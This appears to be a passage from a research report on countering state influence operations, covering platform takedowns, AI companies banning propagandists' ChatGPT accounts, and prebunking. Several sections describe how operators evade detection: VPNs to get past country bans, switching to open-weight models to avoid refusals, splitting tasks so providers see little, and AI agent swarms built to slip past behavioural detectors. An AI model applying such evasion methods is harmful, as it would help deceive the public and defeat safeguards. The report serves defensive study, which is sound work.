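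By late 2024, the operation consisted of large numbers of crude advertisements, each with a little text over an image and no link to an outside site. The accounts behind them made no attempt to build a following. Meta says that its automated systems typically blocked the advertisements before anyone saw them. In late January 2026 the activity suddenly stopped. It resumed in March with the same tactics but a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. In late May it went back to targeting France and Germany, but not Israel, which had been one of its main targets.

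Removal may not explain the pause, because Meta had been blocking the campaign for years before January and went on blocking it after March. The operators may have been short of money or busy with their other projects, which had multiplied. Meta also removed three smaller campaigns that it linked to the Social Design Agency or to ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation that the US Justice Department has connected to Doppelganger. One posed as local news outlets for readers in the EU and Ukraine. Another promoted a pro-Russian party in Armenia's June 2026 election, using AI-generated people whose videos matched their profile photos. The third ran slanted opinion polls and advertised the results as statistics.

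The follower counts for these three campaigns add up to about 30,000, though some accounts probably followed more than one. Meta argues that constant pressure degrades the quality of such campaigns. That fits what happened to the original campaign, but the offshoots look more carefully made than the advertisements they accompanied. A separate pro-Russian network, run from France and Spain, had Pages with about 184,200 followers when Meta removed it. It had built an audience with non-political patriotic material before adding political posts. Evidently, even when a platform blocks one operation almost completely, another can promote the same interests.

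X was slower than Meta to act against Doppelganger, which allows a rough comparison. In spring 2024, Stanford's researchers found seven Doppelganger websites with matching accounts still active on X, one of which had apparently replaced a suspended account. Meta had by then reported that such brands were gone from its own apps. The difference suggests that enforcement changed what the operators could do on a platform. However, the seven accounts had few followers and got little engagement on X either. Removal therefore probably reduced Doppelganger's audience by less than Meta's blocking figures might suggest.

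Doppelganger also spread to new platforms. In January 2025, FDD, a Washington think tank, described its expansion onto Bluesky. Meta itself concludes from this and other kinds of abuse that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". Removal is therefore better judged by how much an operation loses each time it has to move.

### How operators replace what they lose

In June 2020, Twitter announced that it had removed 7,340 accounts linked to Turkey's ruling party, the AKP. Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee (2021), in *Information Operations in Turkey*, looked for parts of the operation that were still on the platform. They started with 13 live accounts that had interacted with the removed ones and posted similar material, then collected those accounts' followers and the accounts they followed. They excluded President Erdoğan and everyone he followed, and kept only accounts opened since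 the start of 2020, which left 7,973 suspected accounts.

That total is slightly larger than the number Twitter removed, but it does not show that the operation fully replaced itself, because sincere AKP supporters would also follow pro-government accounts. By December 2021, Twitter had suspended 2,454 of the suspects, or 31%. The researchers trained a language model on the removed accounts' tweets to recognise the operation's style, and it classed 79% of the suspended suspects as state-linked. It also classed 4,181 of the still-live accounts as state-linked, although a model trained on pro-government tweets may not reliably distinguish paid supporters from enthusiastic ones. The researchers identified only 169 accounts as direct replacements for particular removed ones, about 2% of the original network. The true number of replacements is probably between 169 and several thousand.

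Of the 1,426 removed accounts that tweeted in 2020, 1,422 sent their last tweet in January, five months before Twitter's announcement. During that month they interacted with the newer accounts 530 times, mostly by retweeting them. They also posted "follow trains", which are lists of accounts with a request to follow them all. Twitter may have suspended most of the old accounts in January, or the operators may have expected to be removed and used the old accounts to build a following for the newer ones. In the second case, the operators would have kept some of the audience that removal was supposed to take away.

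Operations can also survive because platforms do not act together. On 30 November 2023, Meta published the names of 90 accounts on X that it had connected to networks from China, Russia and Iran. Stanford FSI found that X had removed only four of them by 16 February 2024, when *The Washington Post* reported that the networks were still on X. About 12 days later, X suspended another 81. X may have been unable to confirm Meta's findings, but the timing suggests that it acted because of the press coverage rather than Meta's list. The Stanford researchers found 21 more accounts that seemed to belong to the Chinese network, and ten of those were still active that spring.

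For the Chinese accounts, the delay probably made little difference to the public. The 85 that Meta had named had a total of 5,739 followers, an average of 67 each. The Russian brands had larger audiences and kept more of them because they were also on other platforms. One of them, Military Wave, had 54 followers on X but over 31,000 subscribers on Telegram. Another, People's Press, lost its X account but continued on Telegram and on TikTok, where it had 13,200 followers. After several European countries blocked an earlier People's Press Telegram channel, its operators had told subscribers to follow them to a new one. Operators can use any channel they still have to direct followers to new accounts, so a removal that leaves one large channel untouched may accomplish very little.

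Some operators plan to lose every account. By the time Ichikawa and colleagues checked, X had suspended 96.8% of the coordinated accounts they identified, but those accounts had already published about 495 million posts, or roughly 675 each. With n at 675 instead of 20 in the cost formula, a ten-cent account would add only about 0.015 cents to the cost of each post. The researchers checked for suspensions only once, afterwards, so it is unclear whether X ended the accounts' activity or suspended them after the operators had finished with them.

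The high suspension rate did not prevent surges either. Between April and June 2025, the coordinated accounts' share of posts in the researchers' data rose from 5.6% to 22.8%. An earlier surge began in November 2024, five days after X started paying its premium users according to the engagement they received. The researchers consider the link between the payments and the surge tentative, but if it is real, X was rewarding the behaviour of coordinated accounts while also removing them.

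Most of this activity was spam. Political claims made up 0.038% of the posts, and X had suspended every account that posted mainly political claims. Ichikawa and colleagues traced reactions to the 116,532 coordinated posts that drew at least 1,000 reactions each, and found that in most categories the reactions came mainly from other coordinated accounts. The exception was posts with explicit sexual or illicit-trade vocabulary, which drew about 40% of their reactions from outside the Chinese-language population.

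Spamouflage, which Google calls Dragonbridge, also persisted without attracting much of an audience. It kept operating after losing tens of thousands of channels and accounts. In *Over 50,000 Instances of DRAGONBRIDGE Activity Disrupted in 2022* (2023), Google reported that more than 80% of the operation's videos had fewer than 100 views.

### How much reach removal takes away

The best evidence that removal cuts reach comes from removing accounts that are hard to replace. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) used a panel of more than 500,000 American users to study Twitter's removal of about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Besides the expected fall in misinformation from the removed users, people who had followed them also shared less of it, and many other frequent sharers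 of misinformation left Twitter on their own.

The researchers could not determine how much of the decline was due to the removals, because the attack was also changing what people posted. The removed accounts also differed from most accounts in an influence operation. Many belonged to real people who had spent years gathering followers and lost that audience along with the account. An operator who loses an account with 67 followers can buy another for a few cents and recover almost everything they lost.

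A platform's persistence also seems to matter. *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* (Amarasingam, Maher and Winter, 2021) compares two efforts by Europol, the EU's police agency, and Telegram to remove jihadist channels. The first, in October 2018, had little lasting effect. After the second, in November 2019, new channels had much shorter lives and the networks struggled to rebuild. Jihadist groups were easier to recognise than most influence operations because they wanted supporters to know who they were. They also needed stable channels where those supporters could find them, whereas operations such as Spamouflage have few supporters to lose touch with.

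The sooner a platform removes a post, the more views it prevents. Suppose half of a post's views arrive within a half-life h, half of the remainder within the next h, and so on. Removing the post after time t then prevents a fraction 2^(−t/h) of its views. The table applies this formula to posts with three different half-lives.

| Removed after | Half-life of 30 minutes | Half-life of one day | Half-life of one week |
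|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 25% prevented | 97% prevented | over 99% prevented |
| One day | almost none | 50% prevented | 91% prevented |
| One week | almost none | under 1% prevented | 50% prevented |

By this estimate, X's removal of the accounts after a three-month delay in 2024 prevented almost none of the views of posts that were already up when Meta named the accounts. Removal could only stop the accounts from posting again.

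Platforms have more time to remove posts that spread widely, because every share can set off further shares. Suppose each share leads to r more on average, with r below 1, and the direct shares of a single post have a half-life of h. In the simplest model of this process, the half-life of the whole cascade is h/(1 − r). If h is 30 minutes and r is 0.5, the cascade's half-life is only an hour. If r is 0.98, it is 25 hours, and removal after a day still prevents about half of the spread that would follow the original post. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) used a model of this kind to assess a 24-hour deadline for removals under EU rules. It found that the deadline could reduce harm from the most harmful content, even on a platform as fast as Twitter.

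In these models, removal ends the spread. In practice, deleting an original post usually deletes its reposts too, but copies, screenshots and news reports survive. The Russian operation Storm-1516 relies on its stories surviving in this way. Clemson University researchers who track the operation told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that the operators invent a story, place it online and get influencers to introduce it to communities likely to believe it. Real users then repeat it without knowing where it came from.

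The Clemson team measured how much attention 11 stories about President Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance received on X. Many contained a word new to posts about him, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could compare how often it appeared before and after the story was published. On average, about 8% of posts about Zelenskyy in the following week concerned the new story. This doesn't show how many people believed the stories, because a post mocking the Cartier story would presumably count too. Still, 8% is far more attention than Spamouflage seems to have ever attracted. Removing fake accounts has little effect on such an operation once its stories are circulating, because real people are spreading them.

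Where an operation does depend on its own accounts, platforms can do more damage by removing the best-connected ones. *Error and Attack Tolerance of Complex Networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) showed that networks held together by a few highly connected members survive random losses but break apart when those members are removed. Removing the 15 or so pro-Russian accounts on X with tens of thousands of followers would therefore do more damage than removing thousands of ordinary ones. Operators can design around this weakness, though. Merhi and colleagues found that the Turkish accounts organised themselves into groups that promoted one another, and that the network stayed connected as individual accounts disappeared.

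### What platforms disclosed before the 2026 midterms

Outsiders could once check what a takedown had achieved. In October 2022, shortly before the US midterms, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks it had removed, three connected to China and three to Iran. DiResta, who worked on the analysis, reports that 592,333 of the networks' 705,864 tweets, or 84%, received no likes. Large numbers of accounts had been active, but Americans dominated the conversations they tried to join.

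X disclosed much less in 2026. In late August it announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy in a way X thought "could manipulate a legitimate debate", according to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026). DiResta points out that X did not explain what the other 199,800 had done or how much engagement the 200 had received, and that politicians soon treated the larger number as the size of the campaign against data centres. A Clemson researcher independently reconstructed some of the activity. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that most of the accounts had no engagement.

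The episode shows that a justified removal can still mislead the public. Many Americans had their own reasons to worry about electricity prices, but the announcement made it easier to dismiss them as dupes of a Chinese campaign that almost nobody had seen.

On 14 October, X said it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts in three networks linked to Iran, Russia and China. According to Grenada Chronicle's *X suspends 13,000 accounts, alleging foreign influence ahead of US midterms* (2026), the accounts had targeted politicians "across the political spectrum". Nine days later, Bond's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reported that researchers were seeing Kremlin-backed groups return to tactics from earlier elections. On 30 October, Graphika said it had found Spamouflage accounts posing as American voters on X, including one that appeared to have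 replaced a removed account. It also flagged an account with more than 200,000 followers that presented itself as a Philippine culture blog but now posted pro-China and divisive American material. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked the account or bought it.

That last account shows that a count of removals can be misleading, because its potential audience was about as large as that of 3,000 of the Chinese accounts Meta had named in 2023 combined. Meta's August report is more useful here than X's announcements because it gives follower numbers. It describes an Iranian network of 35 accounts that posed as Americans and had about 79,400 followers on Instagram. Meta removed the network before the election. Follower numbers are still only a rough guide to how many real people saw its posts.

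Darren Linvill, co-director of the Clemson centre, told Tang (2026) in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* that there was "no chance" of Spamouflage tipping a real political debate. He thought it was more effective at harassing members of the Chinese diaspora and silencing views that Beijing dislikes. A hundred abusive replies that nobody else reads may still drive their target offline, so removing accounts with no audience can have benefits that engagement figures do not measure.

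All of these disclosures cover only the operations that companies catch, and nobody can count the ones they miss. Outside discoveries, such as the 21 extra accounts that Stanford found, show that platforms miss some, but not how many. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many fake accounts there were to begin with. The NATO centre knew this in its 2025 test because it had bought the engagement itself. About half of those commercial accounts lasted five weeks, a worse result for the platforms than any figure they have chosen to publish.

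### Whether AI swarms would erase the signals

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that behavioural detection may not keep working. It describes groups of AI agents (programs that can plan and carry out tasks on their own), each controlling a persona with a persistent identity and memory. The agents could join real communities, adapt to the responses they get and coordinate with little human supervision. Because they would not post the same text at the same time, detectors that look for copies and synchronised activity could miss them.

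Operators could eliminate some of the signals that investigators use, most easily repeated wording. The timing of posts is not much more reliable, since the coordinated accounts on X differed from others by only one bit on that measure, and many pro-Russian accounts already go quiet for part of each day as if their owners were asleep. An AI swarm would also have less need to coordinate in public. The Turkish accounts recognised one another by shared hashtags and group names in their profiles, which made them easier for researchers to find. Agents can take their instructions from the same program without leaving such traces on the platform.

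Other signals come from how operators obtain and run accounts, and better software does not necessarily remove them. Thousands of personas still need phone numbers, devices and internet connections. Buying these in bulk leaves patterns, and operators pay more if they buy them separately. The agents must also be useful to the operator, and if they all promote the same website, they create the kind of connection that structured the "Mother-Child" network. Agents that promote nothing in common are harder to detect, but they cannot make a particular post or account look popular.

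This reply works best against swarms that amplify content. It is weaker against agents that each argue for a position many real people hold, in separate conversations and in their own words. A common aim would not distinguish a thousand such agents opposing aid to Ukraine from a thousand voters who oppose it, so investigators would have to rely almost entirely on technical signals. Only the platforms can see those signals, so outsiders would be even less able to check the investigators' conclusions.

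Meta says it has not yet seen threat actors use agentic AI extensively at scale. It believes defenders have an advantage for now, but that this is "likely not indefinite". This offers some reassurance about the networks Meta can detect, but the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues fear would be dangerous because they evade detection, so they would not appear in Meta's reports. Platforms could measure how well they detect swarms by letting independent testers run harmless ones of known size and counting how many of the accounts are caught. Until someone does this, the absence of swarms from threat reports has at least two plausible explanations. Detection may be good enough to deter operators from using swarms, or ordinary fake accounts may survive so easily that operators have little reason to build anything better.

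## Banning operators from commercial AI models

Platforms usually see an influence operation only once its accounts start posting, but an AI company may see it earlier because operators use chatbots to draft posts, plan campaigns and write reports to their superiors. OpenAI exposed 30 covert operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI has also shared some findings with other companies and governments. It chooses which cases to publish and rates their reach itself, so any outside evidence is important.

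### What prompts reveal

Prompts show which language the operators work in. The Chinese operators described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and asked for English comments in the voices of various Americans, and people reading X saw only the English. Prompts also contain instructions that the finished post doesn't reveal. One group asked for cartoons attacking US tariffs that showed President Trump but never China or Xi Jinping.

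Investigators can learn more from internal documents. A second Chinese group had ChatGPT edit its work reports, one of which set out a plan for Facebook. Staff would create believable everyday personas that started with lifestyle content, mix ordinary posts with paid advertisements, and keep backup accounts. They would also keep the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. Meta's investigators normally have to infer such a plan from how accounts behave. OpenAI also concluded that the group was probably the social media team of a private technology company working for Chinese provincial governments. A platform might trace the accounts to the company through login records, but those records would not identify the company's clients.

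OpenAI cannot see whether anyone posts what its models write, or how many people read it. It has to search for the text on public sites, which doesn't work if operators rewrite it, post it in closed groups or write it without the model. While tracing the tariffs campaign, OpenAI found a set of X accounts whose supposed owners falsely complained that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from its models. OpenAI connected them to the campaign through behaviour that any outsider could have observed. They repeatedly reposted the campaign's accounts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. X had technical data it could have used to test the connection, and it seems that X, without prompting from OpenAI, suspended the accounts that quoted the post.

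Operators' own reports are poor evidence of what their operations achieved, since the people writing them want to please their superiors. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that the Russian operators it exposed in October 2026 took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

### The disclosed campaigns in order of reach

The table gives OpenAI's ratings on the six-category Breakout Scale. For the October 2026 cases, it uses the ratings that Johnson and Bot Mutiny report.

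| Campaign | Main use of ChatGPT that OpenAI saw | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" (China) | Short comments and cartoons, in bulk | One |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" (China) | Comments, comic strips and edited images | No separate rating |
| "Stop News" (Russia) | Articles and video scripts | Two |
| "Bogus Bylines" (Iran), comments | Batches of social media comments | Two |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Posts promoting the institute | Low Three |
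| "Bogus Bylines" (Iran), articles | Polishing articles and pitches to editors | Four |
| "Dark Clark" (Russia) | Reports to a superior | Five |

Of these campaigns, the one about tariffs most resembles the automated operation in the cost model. Its operators requested large batches of colloquial comments in English, Chinese, Italian and Japanese, and set short character limits. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Most of the posts got little or no visible response.

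The data-centre campaign used a grievance that many Americans already had. ChatGPT wrote comments blaming AI data centres for rising household electricity bills, and the operators posted them on X with links to genuine news stories about power prices. ChatGPT also helped with code to automate logins on several platforms. People chose the theme, planned the personas and ran the accounts. OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful breakout. The company needs data centres, so it would benefit if the public associated opposition to them with China. Its finding goes against that interest, which makes it easier to believe.

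The Russians behind the International Burke Institute used ChatGPT for a small part of a larger project. Besides the promotional posts, it wrote German-language posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck") that criticised Ukraine and the German government, and it drew logos for a dozen Telegram channels. People copied the scholarly articles and built the website. OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. The institute also used the names of experts who had never heard of it. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one listed expert learned of the site only when a journalist contacted her, and that two others had died before the institute was founded.

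OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers the two campaigns with the highest ratings. In the Iranian one, operators posing as seven invented journalists pitched articles about the US-Iran war to editors. They used ChatGPT to refine the English and draft the pitches, and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes one of the personas, Ervin B. Hoskins, whose biography called him an American freelance writer. X's public account information showed that his account connected through an Android app from West Asia, and Instagram's placed his account there in Iran. An editor who checked either profile might have caught the deception. The articles OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the operators had been placing them for about 15 months when OpenAI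 exposed the campaign.

In the "Dark Clark" campaign, Russian operators used an invented persona, Mia Clark, to run a think tank called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. The operators paid salaries to real researchers in Latin America and directed their work, apparently without telling them that their employer was Russian. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the centre published more than 60 articles, many containing original research.

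Alongside the centre, the operators produced cruder fakes. Antoniuk reports that they used ChatGPT to help write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a clip of a supposed employee of the state water company claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied. In another fake clip, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians.

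In Peru, the operators claimed to have sent schools an email that appeared to come from Lima's education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist. Moscow uses Bandera to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state, and he is also a sensitive subject in Poland. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. According to the operators' own reports, some schools held the events and sent back photographs.

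### Why real outlets and real staff mattered

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI finds, across its 30 cases, that operations that get content into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. The Iranian case allows an unusually clean comparison because the same operators used the same chatbot on the same war. Their articles were rated Category Four and their comments Category Two. The comments took far less effort to produce, and OpenAI found few likes, views or replies.

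The comparison is partly circular. The Breakout Scale defines Category Four by entry into the mainstream media, so a published article can earn the rating regardless of how many people read it. Real readers per dollar would be a better measure, but OpenAI does not report it. Still, one outlet that ran the Iranian articles has nearly two million Facebook followers, an audience that a new X account would take years to build. In terms of the cost formula, the operators accepted a higher cost per article in return for many more views.

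The Social Research Center's hiring suggests the same priority. The Internet Research Agency had hired its PeaceData freelancers because it needed natural English. By 2026 a language model could have written the centre's articles for almost nothing, but the operators still hired people. Real researchers have names that an editor can look up, and they can answer questions about their work. They may also have done better research than a model. Johnson quotes OpenAI calling the centre "the most complex attempt to run a front identity" that it had disrupted.

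The centre's contribution to the campaign's reach is harder to establish. The fakes that drew wide notice were about Bolivian water, the Ukrainian consul and Peruvian schools, and the published accounts do not show that the centre's articles spread any of them. The Peruvian story depended on impersonating a public authority and on newspaper coverage. The centre's staff probably helped the operators look legitimate, but the fakes seem to have drawn most of the attention.

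The Category Five rating also calls for caution. A politician's reaction does fit the definition of that category, but Johnson attributes the high ratings partly to the fact-checks and official denials that the stories provoked. A country with busy fact-checkers and a quick government press office will produce more of both than one without them, even if the same number of people saw the original claim. The rating could also be too low. If anyone could confirm that schools held events on the operators' instructions, that would be the kind of concrete action that defines Category Six.

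In 2024 OpenAI placed the Stop News operation in Category Three, largely because UK-based websites appeared to have formed partnerships with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without their administrators' knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the rating to Category Two.

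### From a ban to a wider removal

In the Burke case, one set of banned accounts led investigators to activity on other platforms. OpenAI began with AI-written social media posts, which linked to the institute's website. One operator's requests for logos and Russian-language summaries pointed to Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye. OpenAI shared what it knew with Meta, which then found and removed accounts on its platforms that promoted the institute.

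OpenAI and Meta each had evidence that the other lacked. OpenAI could see Russian speakers asking ChatGPT to hide their origin, and Meta could see how the accounts logged in and behaved. Šlerka (2026) notes in *International Burke Institute* that both companies tie the institute to a Russian operation. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either finding alone, but Meta's conclusion was not independent because it started from OpenAI's lead.

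The chain stopped at the website, which neither company controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* points out that the site was still online and publishing after the ban. The institute issued a statement defending its legitimacy as a think tank and corrected one of the errors that OpenAI had publicized. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that the site had removed the Australian food scientist's name from the migration paper and credited one of the paper's real authors instead. The exposure may have reduced the institute's credibility, but it also showed the operators what to fix.

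Similarly, banning the Iranian operators from ChatGPT does not remove the articles they have already published, and Antoniuk notes that OpenAI did not name the outlets. Unless an editor withdraws or labels an article, a reader who finds it through a search engine will have no reason to doubt the byline.

### Whether bans last

Stop News is the best-documented test of whether a ban keeps an operator away. A Russian marketing company appears to run the operation, which publishes on websites made to look like news outlets in Africa and the UK. OpenAI banned its accounts and described the operation in October 2024. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had banned more accounts that had been producing content for the same sites.

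It is unclear how long the operators went without ChatGPT, but they did not stop work for long. By January 2025, about three months after the first disclosure, the operation's TikTok account was showing an AI newsreader who praised Russia. OpenAI's models do not appear to have generated the newsreader.

The operators did change how they worked. In 2024 they generated unusually large numbers of images with OpenAI's tools, but by 2025 they rarely did. VIGINUM also observed a drastic fall in AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published their reports. The operators concentrated on text and short videos instead. In the most elaborate cases, they had ChatGPT write a script in Russian, split it into two-sentence snippets and write a prompt for each snippet that they could give to another company's video model. ChatGPT then translated the whole script into French. The operators may have given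 up images because the bans made them harder to produce, because publicity had made them easier to recognise, or because they thought video would be more effective.

The operation did only a little better. Its main X account on Africa had 172 followers in August 2025, and its most successful post had four retweets. The newsreader's TikTok and YouTube channels had about 1,900 followers each. Fifty YouTube videos drew about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared them or the media had cited them. The bans probably do not explain these low numbers, because the operation had weak distribution in both years.

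Like Stop News, the operation Storm-2035 returned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) lists it under the heading "Recidivist Influence Activity". OpenAI noticed these returns, but an operator who came back with new payment details, a different writing style and a new topic might look like a new customer.

Every foreign campaign from 2026 in the table had already got around a country-wide ban. OpenAI does not allow access to ChatGPT from Russia or China, and the operators there used virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where a user is connecting from. The Iranian operators did the same. Such bans may discourage casual users, but they evidently did not stop people whose job was to conceal where they were.

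### Moving to another model

A banned operator can switch to a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) links an operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year to the same actor as "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI made the connection because Anthropic had published enough detail. Otherwise, each company might have believed it was dealing with a separate threat.

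An operator that already subscribes to two companies' models loses little when one of them closes its account. Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's organisation, was paying for both ChatGPT and Claude, according to a July 2026 investigation that Lautman describes. The investigators found the subscription invoices and tied them to a man coordinating the network's work in the Central African Republic. Dark Clark's operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and claimed credit for some of its past activities, but neither OpenAI nor the July investigation established that they belonged to it.

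If every commercial provider shared its findings promptly, operators would run out of willing suppliers, but they could still run an open-weight model on their own computers. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for what officials call "cyber special operations", which include online harassment and covert influence, emphasises locally run Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI also reports that one group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware asked it to research what they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download.

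OpenAI called it ironic that the data-centre and tariffs campaigns had nevertheless used an American model to write about American AI, and said it could not tell why. The operators may have wanted better colloquial English, or they may have been contractors who never received the strategy or ignored it. OpenAI's reports can cover only operators who chose a commercial model, so readers can infer little from these cases about how many others have already left. Platforms and outside researchers may find posts by those who left, but they can seldom tell from a post which model wrote it.

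An open-weight model does not need to match the best commercial ones to be useful for influence operations. In December 2021, GPT-3 could already write articles that, with a little human editing, were about as persuasive as real covert propaganda. A model nearly five years behind the leaders in late 2026 could therefore still produce a convincing article. An older or smaller model would be at a greater disadvantage in tasks such as writing reliable code, making realistic video or running many personas without supervision. A state contractor could probably provide the computers and technical staff needed to run a good open-weight model, while a small marketing firm might prefer a subscription to a commercial one.

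Operators who leave commercial models would also avoid refusals, a milder safeguard than a ban. The data-centre group asked ChatGPT for abusive comments about Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", and the model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. A commercial provider can improve its model's refusals for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot prevent someone who runs it from retraining it to comply.

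### Denial, delay and intelligence

The cost model suggests that a ban denies little to an operator who can switch. In the worked example, going back to human writers would add about $0.50 to the cost of each post, or $500 a day for an operation publishing 1,000 posts daily. If opening another account takes an afternoon, the ban costs the operator less than $500. Many operators would presumably post less until they had access again.

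A ban hinders the more elaborate operations even less. Dark Clark mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see its models creating the campaign's content. Without ChatGPT, the operators would have had to write the reports themselves. The Iranian operators would have lost more, because their invented Western journalists needed fluent English to get past editors, but they could have used another model or hired a copy editor. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's judgement that the October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

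An operator banned two days before an election may not have time to recover. One who has automated the whole operation through a single provider has more to rebuild than one who pastes comments by hand. None of the disclosed cases includes a measurement of how long a ban delayed the operator. For Stop News, outsiders know only that its AI newsreader was on TikTok within about three months.

The strongest argument for monitoring commercial models is the intelligence it produces. The operators' use of ChatGPT revealed to OpenAI the Burke Institute's Telegram channels, Dark Clark's wage scales and the data-centre group's plan for avoiding detection on Facebook. Platforms can use such information to find accounts that never posted AI-written text. Exposure can also damage a front organisation in a way a ban cannot. The Social Research Center depended on staff who did not know whom they were working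 for, and some may leave now that they can find out.

When a company bans an operator, it can no longer see what the operator is doing. Waiting would reveal more of the network, but the company's model would keep helping the operation in the meantime. OpenAI has not explained how it decides when to act. A reasonable rule would depend on what the model is contributing. Letting a Category One operation generate another week of unread comments does little harm if it helps the company identify who is paying for them, but continuing to polish articles for the Iranian operators would have put more propaganda in front of real readers.

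Publishing reports makes the trade-off harder, because operators can read them too. A careful operator could use a local model for plans, wages and internal reports, and a commercial chatbot only to improve the English in its articles. The AI company would then see only requests to edit articles about foreign policy, much like those it gets from students and journalists. So far, few of the exposed operators seem to have been that careful. In 2026, after two years of case studies about operators who had revealed themselves in their prompts, Dark Clark's operators were still using ChatGPT to write about whom to hire and fire.

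## Warning people in advance through prebunking

Prebunking warns people before they see an influence operation's message, so unlike bans and removals, it does not depend on finding the operator. But defenders have to reach people before the operators do, and those people have to remember the warning when they see the message.

### Inoculation theory

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes the vaccine analogy behind the theory, in which a weakened argument prompts a person to develop defences against the full-strength version, just as a weakened pathogen prompts the body to make antibodies.

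A standard treatment combines a forewarning that someone may try to mislead the audience, an example of the argument or trick in a form too mild or silly to persuade anyone, and a refutation. The forewarning is meant to create what psychologists call threat, the realisation that one's own view is open to attack. According to *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, more threat does not necessarily produce more resistance. People may only need enough of it to start defending themselves.

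In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested a treatment of this kind against a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the climate. Among people who read the petition unprepared, the average estimate of scientific agreement fell from 84% to 80%. Among those who read an inoculation message first, it rose from 85% to 92%.

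### Claims and techniques

The climate message is claim-specific prebunking, which requires defenders to predict the false claim. Election officials often can, because allegations of fraud recur from one election to the next. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) tested a message before the 2022 US midterms that warned people about false claims and described the security measures protecting the vote. The message raised the share of people who said Joe Biden was the rightful winner in 2020 from 71.8% to 75.4%, and from 32.5% to 38.5% among Republicans. About a month later, people who had read it still thought fraud had been less common in 2020 than the comparison group did, but most other effects were no longer detectable. A similar message in Brazil after the 2022 presidential election increased confidence in elections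 and reduced belief in fraud.

Carey and colleagues then repeated the American experiment with and without the forewarning. Only the version without the forewarning significantly raised confidence in elections and lowered belief in fraud, although the difference between the two versions was too small to be conclusive. The forewarning did help people distinguish true statements about election fraud from false ones. The researchers concluded that new facts about election security, rather than the warning, had raised confidence. If so, this kind of prebunking works largely by giving people accurate information early.

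Technique-based prebunking teaches people to recognise a method of manipulation. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made short videos about five methods: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. They used humorous, non-political examples so that viewers would not feel the videos were attacking their own side.

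Prebunking a manipulation technique should be less sensitive to how much an operator publishes. Suppose an operator invents 500 false claims, 100 of which present a false choice between two options. Claim-specific prebunking would need a separate set of facts and a separate campaign for each of those 100. A single video about false dichotomies could prepare people for all of them, and for later claims that use the same technique. Rewording alone does not defeat a claim-specific prebunk, since the same facts answer every version of a claim. But AI also makes new claims easier to produce. DC Weekly's operators, for example, used GPT-3 to cover a wider range of topics.

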